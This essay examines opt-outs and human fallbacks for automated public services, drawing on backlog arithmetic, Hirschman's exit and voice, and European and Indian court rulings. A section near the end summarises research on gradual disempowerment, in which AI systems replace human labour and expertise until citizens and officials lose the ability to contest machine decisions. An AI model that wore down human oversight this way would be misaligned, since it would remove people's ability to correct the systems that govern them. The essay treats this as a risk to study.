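The harm from an undersized fallback can last much longer than the outage. Suppose an agency receives 100 claims a day and has enough staff to process five of them on paper. The main system then fails for 95 days, the length of one real outage. Each day 95 claims go unanswered, so the backlog when the system returns is 95 × 95, or 9,025 claims.

New claims keep arriving, so if the restored system can handle 120 a day, it reduces the backlog by 20 a day and needs about 451 days, or 15 months, to clear what built up during the three-month outage. If the agency takes claims in order, a parent who applies on the day of the repair waits about 75 days, and one who applies a year later still waits two weeks.

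In general, the backlog is the length of the outage multiplied by the daily shortfall, and the recovery time is the backlog divided by the spare capacity afterwards. An agency can therefore prepare by having more paper staff during the outage or more capacity after it. With enough paper staff for 50 claims a day, the backlog would be 4,750 and would take 238 days to clear. With enough paper staff for only the original five claims a day, but capacity for 200 a day afterwards, the agency would clear all 9,025 in about 90 days. The second option shortens the recovery more but leaves almost everyone without a decision during the outage.

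The example treats every claim as equally urgent and assumes that nobody gives up or applies twice. It also leaves out the simplest fallback, temporarily changing the rule. An agency with a copy of last month's payment file could pay existing claimants the same amount again and make provisional payments to new ones. Some of the money would go to people who were not entitled to it, and the agency would have to recover it or write it off. In exchange, families would not have to wait for money while the agency worked through the backlog of checks.

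### Why a system can be hard to leave

In a 1989 model, the economist Brian Arthur explained how a technology can win because it was ahead early. The model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a system becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Suppose agencies choose one at a time between two login systems, A and B. Half would do better with A by four points and half with B by four points, but every earlier adopter adds one point to a system's value. At first each agency picks the system that suits it. Once A is five adopters ahead, even the agencies suited to B choose A, and B never gains another user. The chance order in which agencies choose can therefore decide the winner permanently. Arthur showed that the winner may even be the system that would have served everyone worse in the long run, since early users choose by what each system offers at the time.

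Other economists, notably Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, have doubted that markets often settle on a worse technology, because the owner of a better one can profit by helping people switch. Unlike the scattered buyers in a market, a ministry can order every agency to use system A, giving that system the decisive lead in a day, but it can also order them all to stop using it.

The cost of switching usually keeps a ministry with its current supplier. Suppose that transferring the records, rebuilding the connections and running both systems side by side would cost £60 million, and that a better system would save £5 million a year. The savings over ten years would be £50 million, so it makes sense for the ministry to stay. The supplier could raise its price by almost £1 million a year before leaving became worthwhile, which gives it a strong position in any dispute. If the ministry had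 insisted on standard data formats and tested its ability to export the records, the move might have cost £40 million, and the same savings would have justified it.

An agency can also become locked in without a contract, as it loses staff who know how to do the work by hand. If 20 clerks can decide a claim on paper, 15% of those remaining leave each year and nobody trains replacements, about nine are left after five years and four after ten. The paper procedure may still be in the manual, but the agency could no longer use it to process many claims. HMRC had a mild form of this problem in 2025, when it judged the payroll check too complicated for its temporary staff. Regular practice, such as deciding a small share of ordinary claims by hand each month, would slow the loss, but it costs money even in years without an outage.

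### When one central system is better

Defenders of central systems can accept this arithmetic and still prefer one good system to many poor ones. A large platform can afford specialist security staff and someone on duty all night, and one repair protects every service that uses it. Ten agencies running their own copies of the same commercial software have to install each repair ten times, and an attacker needs only one agency to be late. Because they run the same software, their systems also share many causes of failure.

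Ten agencies could each run a system with 99% availability or share one platform with 99.9%. With separate systems, each service would be down for about 88 hours a year, or 876 hours across all ten. On the shared platform, each would be down for about nine hours, or 88 across all ten, so users of every service would be better off on average. The separate systems would do less harm overall only if an hour without a service were more than ten times as bad when the other nine were also down. That could be true in a long outage, when neighbours, charities and call centres cannot help everybody at once, but it seems unlikely for an outage of an hour or two.

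The same kind of comparison works for errors. Suppose the shared model wrongly rejects 4% of eligible applicants, while two separate agencies would each wrongly reject 10%. For every 100 eligible people who apply for both benefits, wrongful rejections fall from 20 to eight, but the number of people rejected twice rises from one to four. The shared model would have to wrongly reject fewer than 1% to reduce both figures. Between 1% and 10%, the choice depends on how much worse it is to lose both benefits than to lose one, and on whether people rejected twice can get a review that does not use the model.

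Repairing a fault for everyone at once also requires somebody to notice it. Hedden and Raghavan think that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, because its results trace back to one ranking. But with separate systems, somebody may ask why one region refuses twice as many claims as its neighbour, and a single national rule allows no such comparison. In another of their simulations, people had to find out by trial which of two options was better. Separate groups that did not share results identified the better option more often than a single group that shared everything, because early bad luck could lead everyone in the single group to reject it. A central agency can get much of the same benefit by deliberately trying different procedures on small samples of claims.

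A backup for a central platform can also be much cruder than the platform and still prevent most of the downtime. If the platform is down for nine hours a year, and a separate route with enough capacity for everyone works nine times out of ten during those outages, the service is unavailable for less than an hour a year.

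## How exit could strengthen or weaken oversight

A second route with its own staff can keep a service going when the main system is down. It may also affect how well the agency runs the main system the rest of the time, because people who can leave might put pressure on the agency. Most writing about this goes back to Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which gives reasons to doubt that leaving always helps.

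### How leaving can make a monopoly comfortable

Hirschman asked how firms, associations and states find out that they are getting worse, and what makes them recover. They can learn of the decline when customers stop buying or members complain. He thought exit works only if some customers leave quickly enough to alarm a firm's managers while others stay long enough to give it the money and time to fix its problems.

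His best-known example is the Nigerian railway of the 1960s. It performed poorly even on long hauls, such as carrying peanuts from the north of the country to the ports, where trains should have had an advantage over lorries. Hirschman concluded that competition from lorries had made the railway less likely to improve, when it ought to have done the opposite. The shippers who minded delays most had switched to road, so the railway no longer had to deal with their complaints, and it could bear the lost revenue because public money covered its deficits. He saw a similar pattern in state schools, where the most demanding parents moved their children to private ones.

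A tax-funded benefits agency resembles the railway in that its budget doesn't fall when a claimant stops using its website. But the shippers who left the railway were the ones best able to make trouble, while people who avoid a government website may be older, poorer or less used to computers than those who stay. If so, the more articulate users stay and keep complaining about the website. The telephone line is then more likely to decline than the website, because the people best able to complain about it don't use it.

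Hirschman had assumed that leaving usually takes no effort, while complaining takes time and effort. In a later essay on the book, he wrote that such comparisons had underrated voice, partly because the effort of taking part can become a benefit. Leaving a public service is rarely without drawbacks either. Parents who claimed child benefit by post, for example, had to wait for the first payment.

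Hirschman (1993) revised his account further in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. For most of East Germany's forty years, emigration and protest had worked mainly as alternatives. People who might have led an opposition went west, and the regime expelled some of its critics. In 1989 the two began to reinforce each other. After Hungary opened its border with Austria, tens of thousands of East Germans left, and those who stayed could see the departures on West German television. Many people who did not want to emigrate then joined the demonstrations. In Leipzig, in the weeks before the Berlin Wall opened, some marchers shouted that they wanted to get out and others that they were staying.

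The departures from East Germany in 1989 were massive and public, and they took away workers the state needed. A quiet move from a website to a telephone line has little in common with them. An agency could publish the number of opt-outs, but that wouldn't guarantee a protest. The collapse surprised many specialists, according to *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006), so they had not foreseen that exit and protest would combine in this way.

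### Whether complaint needs a threat behind it

Some political scientists have gone further than Hirschman and argued that complaint has power only when the person complaining could leave. In a model that William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder published in 2017, a government takes something from a citizen, who can then leave, complain or put up with it. The government gives way only if two conditions hold:

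L > c and g > x

Here L is what the government loses if a citizen leaves, c is what it loses by giving way, g is what she would gain from the concession, and x is what she would lose by leaving. The paper's example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have taken its money abroad.

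The political scientist Scott Gehlbach had reached a similar result in an earlier model. In that model, people who use voice win a share of what the organisation gains by preventing them from leaving, so they win nothing if their departure would not harm it.

A benefit claimant does badly in these models. Suppose correcting an error would cost the agency £20, and the claimant would otherwise give up £1,000 a year in benefits. The Treasury saves money if she leaves, so L is negative and she has no power.

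*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later article, criticises the assumptions of both models. In both, politics is a fight over a fixed amount, the government already knows how its policies affect people, and citizens have already organised. Real governments often misjudge what a policy does, so they can learn something useful from a complaint before anyone threatens them. People are also more likely to organise when they cannot escape individually, for example when a government suddenly raises the price of water.

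On this account, governments respond well when leaving is very easy or when nobody can leave. They respond worst in between, where leaving is too hard for most people but still easy enough to stop them from acting together. If this is right, governments may respond poorly when only some people can use an opt-out. The article derives this pattern from theory, though, and calls for experiments and observational studies to test it. HMRC's reversal over its travel checks fits the pattern but is a single case.

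In *Voting with Your Feet* (2011), the political theorist Mark Warren is less optimistic about people who cannot leave. He argued that in large states voice belongs mostly to people with education, organisation and time, while the rest stay silent. He proposed giving everyone, not only the rich, a usable exit. A school voucher, for instance, lets a poor family take public money to another school.

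Warren's remedy requires another provider, and *Taking Voice Seriously* doubts that public services can offer enough competition, because most families have only a few schools or hospitals within reach. Opting out of an automated public service usually involves no competition, since a parent who writes to HMRC instead of using its website, for example, is still dealing with HMRC.

A government could come closer to Warren's idea in login services by approving several identity providers and paying each according to its number of users. A provider that locked people out would then lose income. Competition over decisions on claims would be harder to defend, because providers could attract claimants by being generous with public money.

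### Four ways an opt-out could help

Even without a competitor, an opt-out might improve oversight because it could warn the agency of problems, penalise it for ignoring them, provide a comparison group that exposes errors, and keep some staff able to do the work by hand. A monopoly with a fixed budget weakens some of these effects more than others.

#### A signal of trouble

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a month, 12,000 of them by telephone, and a faulty website update raises the number of telephone claims to 15,000. The manager can see that something has changed but not what. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, an essay on Hirschman's ideas, makes the same criticism of exit in general and contrasts it with voice, which is rich in information. The agency can solve much of this problem cheaply by asking callers why they did not use the website.

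It is harder to notice people who never get through. If the number of people trying to claim by telephone rises from 12,000 to 15,000 but the line can handle only 12,500, the manager sees a rise of 500. The other 2,500 people are missing from the figures unless the agency also counts abandoned calls. A shop would see the loss of customers in its takings, but a public agency's accounts give no such warning. Exit is therefore a useful signal only if the agency collects the figures and somebody with influence, such as an auditor, reads them.

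#### A threat to the operator

Even an agency with a fixed budget can face a threat from exit if the law obliges it to keep another route open. If a web claim costs £1 to handle and a telephone claim £10, then 100,000 people switching to the telephone in a year cost an extra £900,000. The agency must take that money from its other work, so it has a reason to spend up to £900,000 a year on fixing whatever drives people off the website. This makes L positive in the Clark model.

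The same £900,000 also gives the agency a reason to hide the telephone number, let the queue grow or ask ministers to change the law. The threat of exit therefore depends on a right that the agency cannot withdraw and on someone outside the agency checking waiting times. Even then, other claimants may bear part of the cost, because the money is taken from their service.

#### A comparison group

Comparing clerks' decisions with the software's can help oversight whether or not the agency loses money when people opt out. If clerks refuse 5% of claims and the software refuses 8% of similar ones, someone should find out why. A hundred decisions by clerks would be too few to show that such a gap is unlikely to be chance, but a thousand would be enough.

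Comparing clerks' refusal rates with the software's could mislead, because people who opt out may have unusual circumstances that lead clerks to refuse more or fewer of them. The agency would get a better comparison by sending randomly chosen claims to clerks, which requires nobody to opt out. But it could quietly drop the random sample to save money, whereas claimants would notice if it closed a counter serving people who opt out.

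Neither method can find an error in a part of the system that both groups share. For example, comparing postal with online claimants would probably not have exposed the faulty flight data in HMRC's travel checks.

#### Staff who keep the manual skill

Clerks who regularly decide claims without the software are more likely to recognise when it is wrong. If each clerk needs to decide 500 claims a year to stay in practice, an agency with a million claims a year and an opt-out rate of 1% could keep 20 clerks in practice. They could investigate complaints and train others, but would be far too few to take over in an outage. The clerks also have to make the decisions themselves, because typing a caller's answers into the automated system gives them no practice at deciding claims.

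*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) takes the worry about lost skill much further. Sahoo argues that institutions which treat human judgement as a bottleneck will lose their experts and eventually their ability to contest machines' decisions, even though people keep their votes and formal authority. He recommends reserving some important decisions for people, even though they are slower. In his simulation of a world with much more advanced AI, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 35 years, depending on the safeguards. Those figures reflect the simulation's assumptions and are no guide to any existing agency. The underlying point that skills need practice is more plausible, and a fixed budget doesn't undermine it as long as the clerks keep their jobs.

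### The case for one system without exceptions

Someone who accepts all this may still prefer a universal system with no opt-out. Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* gives a legal version of the argument for such a system. Legislators and officials would still decide the principle for distributing a benefit, but the essay predicts that software built to follow that principle would apply it better than people can in almost every case.

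The essay describes a choice between noise, where two families in the same position get different answers because different clerks handled their claims, and rigidity, where a family in an unusual position gets the standard answer. Public law has mostly tried to prevent rigidity, and in many legal systems a court can overturn a decision if the official never considered the merits of the individual case. Just Security proposes relaxing that rule where the technology is good enough, accepting slightly less individual tailoring in exchange for more equal treatment.

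It also predicts that some systems will become so much better than the people working with them that human intervention makes the results worse. A right to a human decision would then harm the public and, on average, the person who used it. Ben Green's research lends this some support by questioning whether human reviewers reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.

Just Security argues that such a system needs supervision and that the law should focus more on how agencies buy and test software. Agencies would need documents certifying where a system came from and how well it works, a disclosure of any commercial interests, and an evaluation of its likely effects on the people concerned.

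Hirschman's railway example is another argument for requiring everyone to use the same system. If journalists, judges and ministers have to use it, its faults affect people who can get them fixed. An opt-out lets those people avoid the faults without getting them fixed. It also lets a dishonest claimant choose whichever route has the weaker checks. At the prices above, handling 12% of a million claims by telephone instead of online costs an extra £1.08 million a year, which the agency could spend on reducing errors for everybody.

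These are good reasons to want most people on one system, but the argument about human intervention holds only if the software has become better than people at deciding a particular benefit, as Just Security acknowledges. Establishing that requires competent human decisions to compare it with, so an agency that dismissed its clerks first could not make the comparison. Certification at the time of purchase may also go out of date when the supplier updates the software or the law changes. Above all, the essay is about who should decide, and it gives no reason to close the telephone line to people who cannot log in.

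### Collective pressure before individual exit

Other critics want more human control over these systems but think individual opt-outs are a poor way to get it. A mother with two jobs whose payments stop by mistake must learn that she has a right to opt out, find the number, wait in the queue and perhaps accept a slower payment. Even if she succeeds, she fixes only her own case, and the next family meets the same fault. A court ruling or a successful campaign changes the rule for everyone, including people who have never heard of it.

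The burden falls hardest on people with the least time, money and confidence. Richer people can pay an adviser to deal with the agency, or do without the benefit. If opting out becomes the accepted answer to a bad system, officials can also blame those who stay for not leaving. *Taking Voice Seriously* adds the longer-term worry that when members keep leaving, they weaken the ties through which people organise, which take years to build in the same neighbourhoods and associations.

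A central system can make protest easier, since its errors affect many people at once. HMRC made 23,794 suspensions in one exercise. At 50 a week, they would have taken about nine years and might never have made the news.

Collective voice can fail small groups, however. If a login works for 98% of people, the other 2% may be scattered, unaware of one another and afraid to criticise the office that pays them. They are unlikely to win a vote on how much to spend on their problem. Campaigns and lawsuits also take months, and a family without income needs help this week. It seems right to rely mainly on collective pressure to repair the system, but that is a weak reason to deny someone another way to get the service in the meantime. The harder practical question is whether a government would use that alternative as an excuse to postpone the repair.

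### Why staying is not consent

In 1748, David Hume disputed some philosophers' claim that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He wrote that a poor man who knows no foreign language and lives on his daily wages has no real choice about staying. He compared the claim to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. A similar objection applies when people defend a powerful system, as they sometimes do, by pointing out that nobody has to use it.

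The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, asks what would justify power over people who will not realistically give up a system. He writes about what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, systems such as search engines, social media and messaging apps that connect people and shape what they can do to one another. He regards these systems as inescapable because their benefits are so great.

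Lazar therefore asks three questions about the power to govern: what it is for, how its holders use it, and who holds it. A good answer to one doesn't settle the others. He thinks that Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, often reaches reasonable conclusions by excellent procedures, but that it still lacks the authority to govern because the company created it unilaterally. In his view, authority has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

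If Lazar is right, a high rate of use cannot legitimise a public system, since claiming child benefit online does not mean endorsing the website. An opt-out that few people can realistically use adds nothing, and even a good one protects individuals without giving the system the authority he has in mind. But a compulsory system could have that authority if an elected legislature set it up and people could challenge its decisions. His argument therefore counts against both using an opt-out as a substitute for democratic control and the idea that compulsion is always illegitimate.

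Opting out is also valuable because of a power Lazar describes, that of software to prevent disobedience. People can break a law and take the consequences, but software can leave out the forbidden option, so they can refuse only if the designer has provided a way to. Lazar imagines an online society called Pre-Emptopolis, where forbidden acts are impossible and nobody needs to obey. People there could still reasonably ask what gave its designers the right to decide.

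An online form can work like a small part of Pre-Emptopolis. If it has no box for a claimant's situation and blocks her from continuing, she has broken no rule and has no refusal to appeal. A clerk can at least write down the facts and send them to someone who decides. Lazar's account applies better to logins, mailboxes and forms than to software that scores claims for officials, because he does not count tools that only help people analyse a case as intermediaries.

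### When the state no longer needs its citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which leaving and complaining might lose most of their effect. They argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and follow most laws without being forced. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and even a dictator needs police officers who will carry out his orders.

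AI could weaken these ties one at a time. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, the government could fund itself by taxing their profits. If they also did much of the work of the police, the army and the civil service, fewer people could refuse an order. Elections might continue, but a government would risk less by ignoring the results than it does now. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such a state might have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services, so the change could be popular.

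A state funded by AI profits has been compared to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and people who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. Using AI profits to pay everyone an income, an obvious remedy, would make people depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. The benefit system would become the main link between citizens and government, and citizens would have little to bargain with.

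One objection is that people would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. They respond similarly to the suggestion that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check, since influence between them can spread a problem as well as contain it.

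Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. Most no longer work or fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay, yet politicians court them because they vote. Votes may therefore protect people the state does not otherwise need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries whose governments still depend on everyone else's work, and that nobody has seen how elections work without that dependence.

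The evidence on rentier states is also disputed. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, although it was already one and still taxes its people heavily. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries more authoritarian. The analogy is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it cannot show how large the danger is. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how governments behave as they automate.

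The argument does show that a citizen's power to leave is different from the state's need for her, since either can exist without the other.

| | The state needs her | The state does not need her |
|---|---|---|
| **She can leave** | An investor who can move her money abroad gets concessions | A shipper who abandons a subsidised railway does its managers a favour |
| **She cannot leave** | A peasant tied to her land can still make rulers fear a revolt | A claimant in a fully automated state has only votes, courts and other people's sympathy |

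An opt-out right lets people leave an automated service, but it does little to address Kulveit and colleagues' concern that the state may stop needing people. Employing people to make the decisions might do slightly more, because officials can refuse a government's orders. But a few hundred benefits clerks would be a small check on a government that no longer needed anyone else to work.

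## What the law guarantees to people who decline the system

People who want to avoid an automated public service can ask to reach the agency without going online, or ask for a person to decide their case. Separate laws cover these two demands, and a right to one seldom includes a right to the other. For example, someone with a right to a human decision may still have to request it through the website.

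Rights to stay offline are newer and vary more from country to country. In 2023, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights mapped national rules for a report on older people and digital public services and found a patchwork. That same year, voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to an offline life to their constitution. A right worded this way does not specify what an office has to provide, a question Belgium's Constitutional Court took up in 2025.

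### A desk, a telephone and a postal address in Brussels

In early 2024 the Brussels region adopted a law that lets people complete any administrative procedure online. Article 13 also requires public authorities to help people with online forms and to keep an alternative to them, including at least a reception desk, a telephone service and contact by post.

Sixteen organisations, including a literacy charity, disability groups and two trade union federations, challenged two exceptions. One let an authority replace the desk, telephone and post with other measures if these gave at least an equivalent service. The other released an authority from duties that would impose a "disproportionate burden", if it first assessed the burden and documented the result. The law did not define "disproportionate", so the organisations saw this exception as permission for authorities to go entirely digital.

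The Brussels governments replied that the rules covered bodies of very different sizes, and that requiring a tiny one to run all three channels would be unreasonable. They said such a body might do better with home visits or a desk shared with another authority. They also argued that a fixed list would soon go out of date. In their view, the burden exception could reduce the number of non-digital channels but never remove the last one.

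The Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt n° 126/2025* (2025) dismissed the challenge, but only on a reading of the law that gave the organisations most of what they wanted. An early draft had required a desk "and/or" a telephone service. The legislature changed this to "and" after its legal advisers questioned the choice, so the court read the law as requiring all three channels. An authority can replace them only with a non-digital alternative that is at least as good as each of the three, which rules out a video tutorial.

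The court relied on the wording of the burden exception, which refers only to the first part of the article. That part contains the general duties to help people and keep an alternative, while the next part covers the desk, telephone and post. An authority can therefore cite cost to avoid some kinds of help, but not to abolish the three channels or their equivalent.

The court held that the Belgian constitution requires measures sufficient for equal access but prescribes no particular form of non-digital access. People who struggle with digital technology must not lose effective access because no offline route exists, but the judgment gives them no constitutional right to a service counter. Another Belgian legislature could presumably meet the standard with different channels. The Brussels law also allows authorities to require online procedures for people acting in a professional capacity,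 so a self-employed plumber may have to apply online for a business permit, even if he could claim a family benefit by post.

### France's compulsory permit portal

The French government chose to make an online service compulsory and to provide an alternative for people the service failed. Since 2021 it has required a growing range of foreigners to apply for residence permits through a portal called ANEF, the digital administration for foreigners in France. Someone whose permit expires before the state renews it can lose the right to work. Nathalie Latour, who heads a federation of charities that later sued over the portal, told Viva Magazine in *« C’est l’Etat lui-même qui fabrique des sans-papiers »* that the government had introduced it to end enormous queues outside prefectures, the state's local offices. She objected that the portal did not work, but did not oppose putting the procedure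 online.

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, first ruled on the portal in June 2022, in *Conseil national des barreaux, La Cimade et autres*. La Cimade, a charity for migrants, and several other groups argued that French law gives people a right to contact the administration electronically but does not oblige them to. The court agreed, but held that the government could create such an obligation by decree. It found that neither the principles of equality and continuity of public services nor disability law ruled out a compulsory online service altogether.

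It did require that if the government makes an online service compulsory, people must keep normal access to the service and be able to exercise their rights effectively. What this requires depends on the purpose and complexity of the procedure, the consequences for applicants, the quality of the tool, and how well its users can handle online services.

For residence permits, the court required that people who have no internet access or cannot manage the portal receive help. If the portal's design or operation still prevents someone from applying, the government must offer another way to submit the application. *Can individuals be obliged to carry out administrative procedures online?*, the Conseil d'État's English summary of the ruling, ties the need for an alternative to particularly complex or sensitive procedures, so a simple online service with little at stake might not need one.

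The decree promised students help with using the portal but no alternative to it, so the court annulled the decree insofar as it failed to provide one. The help also came late. Students had to use the portal from 1 May 2021, but the ministry did not describe the help until it issued a circular on 20 August, and it planned to have the help fully in place only by 1 November.

The substitute is much narrower than the right in Brussels. A Brussels resident can choose the counter because she prefers it, whereas a permit applicant in France must first try the portal, then ask for help, and show that the portal still does not work. Applicants also cannot keep their data out of the system. La Cimade and the other groups challenged the decree for excluding the right to object to data processing under EU law, but the court upheld the exclusion because states may limit that right for important public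 purposes.

#### A substitute that arrived late

After the ruling, the government took more than nine months to issue the decree creating the substitute, which appeared in the Journal officiel (2023), the state gazette, on 23 March 2023. The decree left the practical details to a later ministerial order. That spring, five organisations complained in LDH's *Dématérialisation des demandes de titre de séjour* that the substitute still had no effect without that order, and that the ministry had meanwhile moved more kinds of permit onto the portal. They wrote that most prefectures had only set up digital help points, which the public could hardly reach and which were often staffed by young people on voluntary civic service. The order came on 1 August 2023, fourteen months after the ruling.

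These organisations are campaigners and were parties to the lawsuits, but the national ombudsman reached similar conclusions. The Défenseur des droits (2025) reported that people living lawfully in France who had followed the rules had lost their status and their jobs solely because the portal had failed. Complaints it received about the portal rose by 400% between 2020 and 2024, according to Europe 1's *Immigration : dix associations attaquent l'État, accusé d'empêcher les étrangers de s'insérer*. Part of that rise must come from the portal's growth rather than from worse service, since in 2020 it handled only students.

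#### What the court ordered in 2026

Ten charities asked the interior minister to repair the portal, received no answer within the legal time limit, and challenged the implied refusal in court in March 2025. On 5 May, the Conseil d'État ruled in *Fédération des acteurs de la solidarité et autres* (2026) that the refusal was unlawful on seven points.

Most of the defects affect people who have already managed to apply. Applicants could not record a new address, and they could correct or add documents only if an official asked for them. Some were refused renewal because a clerk had forgotten to record that they had handed in their old card, and they could not report the mistake through the portal. Certificates proving that someone may stay while the prefecture considers a renewal often arrived late, which left gaps in people's right to reside. Some social security offices rejected these certificates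 because they were not on the official lists of valid documents. Even people whose applications had succeeded could have trouble working, because the certificate they received while waiting for their card did not mention the right to work.

The portal's remaining defect was that it accepted only one application at a time. A student who had married a French citizen might qualify on two grounds, but could not apply on the second until the prefecture had decided the first. A refusal could come with an order to leave the country, and since 2024 failing to obey one has been a reason to refuse a later application. She could mention her marriage in the portal's comments box, but could not attach the documents to prove it.

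The court gave the government twelve months to allow several applications and six months, until about November 2026, to make the other six repairs. It did not specify how to repair the portal. Under the test it applied, judges consider the seriousness of the failures, the measures already taken and the administration's resources, including those it ought to have. The day before the hearing, the minister announced the equivalent of 500 extra full-time staff and two million euros for overtime. The court accepted that this could help considerably but could not yet measure the effect.

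The charities lost their challenge over the substitute because the judges accepted that there might be local failures but did not find a serious national one. The ministry had reported that in the first half of 2025 its contact centre referred 1,546 blocked cases, of which 171 could soon continue online. The prefectures were supposed to handle the other 1,375 through the substitute. In 2024 people had waited an average of 11 days for the substitute after a referral from the contact centre, and eight days after one from a digital help point. The charities' evidence was too weak to contradict these figures.

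At that rate the contact centre would send about 2,750 people a year to the substitute. France granted 955,000 permit renewals in 2025, according to Boursorama's *Titres de séjour* (2026). The small number of referrals could mean that few applicants are completely blocked, or that few blocked applicants get far enough for anyone to record the problem. The figures cannot show which explanation is right, because they count only people whom an official has referred.

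An applicant who files at a counter still needs the prefecture to issue a certificate before her old permit expires, and the social security office to accept it. Offering a second way to apply does not reduce the backlog, which the ministry put at 930,000 files in its April 2026 instruction to prefects.

### Identity systems that are voluntary on paper

The EU's 2024 regulation on the European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for proving one's identity and sharing official documents, makes using the wallet voluntary. Each member state must offer at least one wallet by the end of 2026, but public and private services may not restrict or disadvantage people who do not use one. People without a wallet must still be able to identify themselves by other existing means.

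The protection is broad. It covers banks and employers as well as the state, and makes no exception for cost. But the alternatives to the wallet can also be digital. If a tax office accepts either the wallet or an older national login, a taxpayer can avoid the wallet but still has to use the internet. The rule covers only the identity check, and national law determines how people can contact the service.

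Indian law treats people who cannot use the identity system differently from people who refuse to. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld, by four judges to one, section 7 of the Aadhaar Act, which lets the government require an Aadhaar number for centrally funded benefits. Someone who has not yet been assigned a number can use other identification, but is also expected to apply for one. A resident who objects to the database on principle has no right to collect subsidised grain without a number.

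The government's lawyer assured the judges that nobody would lose a benefit because a fingerprint failed to match. The majority relied partly on that assurance and held that the government should address wrongful exclusions by repairing the system, since the system also brought benefits to very large numbers of poor people. Justice Chandrachud dissented and considered the whole Act unconstitutional, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill, a procedure that limits the upper house's role. He also thought that a person's dignity and access to food should not depend on an algorithm's probabilities.

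The judgment did let people whose parents enrolled them as children leave the system when they turn 18, and it barred the state from refusing children a benefit because they lack an Aadhaar number. Parliament put the right to leave into law in a 2019 amendment, which gives them six months after turning 18 to use it. The amendment also let telecom companies and banks use Aadhaar again with the customer's consent, provided they accept other identification. This is why the agency's chairman can still list telecom enrolment among Aadhaar's uses.

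### A decision that software may not make alone

A French law of 1978 restricted decisions about people that rested only on automated profiles, and an EU directive of 1995 contained an early version of the right to a human decision. That right is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

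Each part of that sentence limits the right. The article covers only decisions, so it does not apply to an agency that merely stores someone's data. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an agency cannot escape the rule by having someone approve every result as a formality, because the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The decision must also have a significant effect. Refusing a benefit clearly qualifies, while choosing the order in which a website lists its services usually does not.

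Software may decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly need legal authorisation, because a benefit claim is not a contract and people who depend on an agency can hardly give free consent.

Article 22 of the GDPR is weaker against governments than it first appears. When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, people have the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect them, which the legislature chooses. The GDPR's introductory text states that these measures should include human intervention, but that text is not binding on its own. Another article lets states restrict Article 22 rights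 for purposes such as taxation and social security.

National rules therefore determine much of a claimant's legal protection. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council allowed agencies to base individual decisions entirely on an algorithm, on several conditions. The agency must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision, be able to explain in detail how it reached the result, and offer an appeal in which the agency does not rely on the algorithm alone. The Council also excluded programs that can revise their own rules without the agency's control and approval. Under the ruling, an agency can use a fixed formula to calculate a benefit without an official's involvement if it meets the conditions.

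German tax law gives people a simple way to get an official to look at their tax return. Tax offices can assess a return entirely by software, but the return has a field for information that the taxpayer thinks the software cannot handle. If she fills it in, an official has to look at the case. She has to know what the field is for, but she does not need to prove an error or wait for a refusal. The office does not have to run a separate service for people who opt out.

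### When an official relies on a score

An agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having software, perhaps at another organisation, score each applicant and then having an official make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this approach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after seeing her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

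The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's final step had counted as a decision, the borrower would have lacked legal protection. The bank could have said that a person made the decision, and it might have been unable to explain the score. SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have denied deciding anything.

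The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right, so an organisation has to comply whether or not anyone complains. This matters in public services because many claimants do not know that software has assessed them.

The reasoning could extend to a welfare office whose staff stop payments whenever a fraud model produces a high score. It would apply less easily if staff gave the score some weight but often decided against it. To show which of these happens, a claimant would need figures that only the agency has, such as how many high scores the staff had overruled in a year. Experiments could test whether reviewers who are free to disagree actually correct errors.

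In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are lawful. The new text would also clarify that software may make a decision alone under a contract even if a person could have made it. Businesses would gain certainty, but privacy campaigners object that people would lose protection. The change would affect public agencies less because the exception for decisions authorised by law would stay much the same. Agencies must follow the 2016 wording until the European Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

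The EU's AI Act will require the makers of high-risk systems, including some that assess eligibility for benefits, to design them so that people can supervise them. This duty concerns how the systems work and does not give claimants a right to refuse them.

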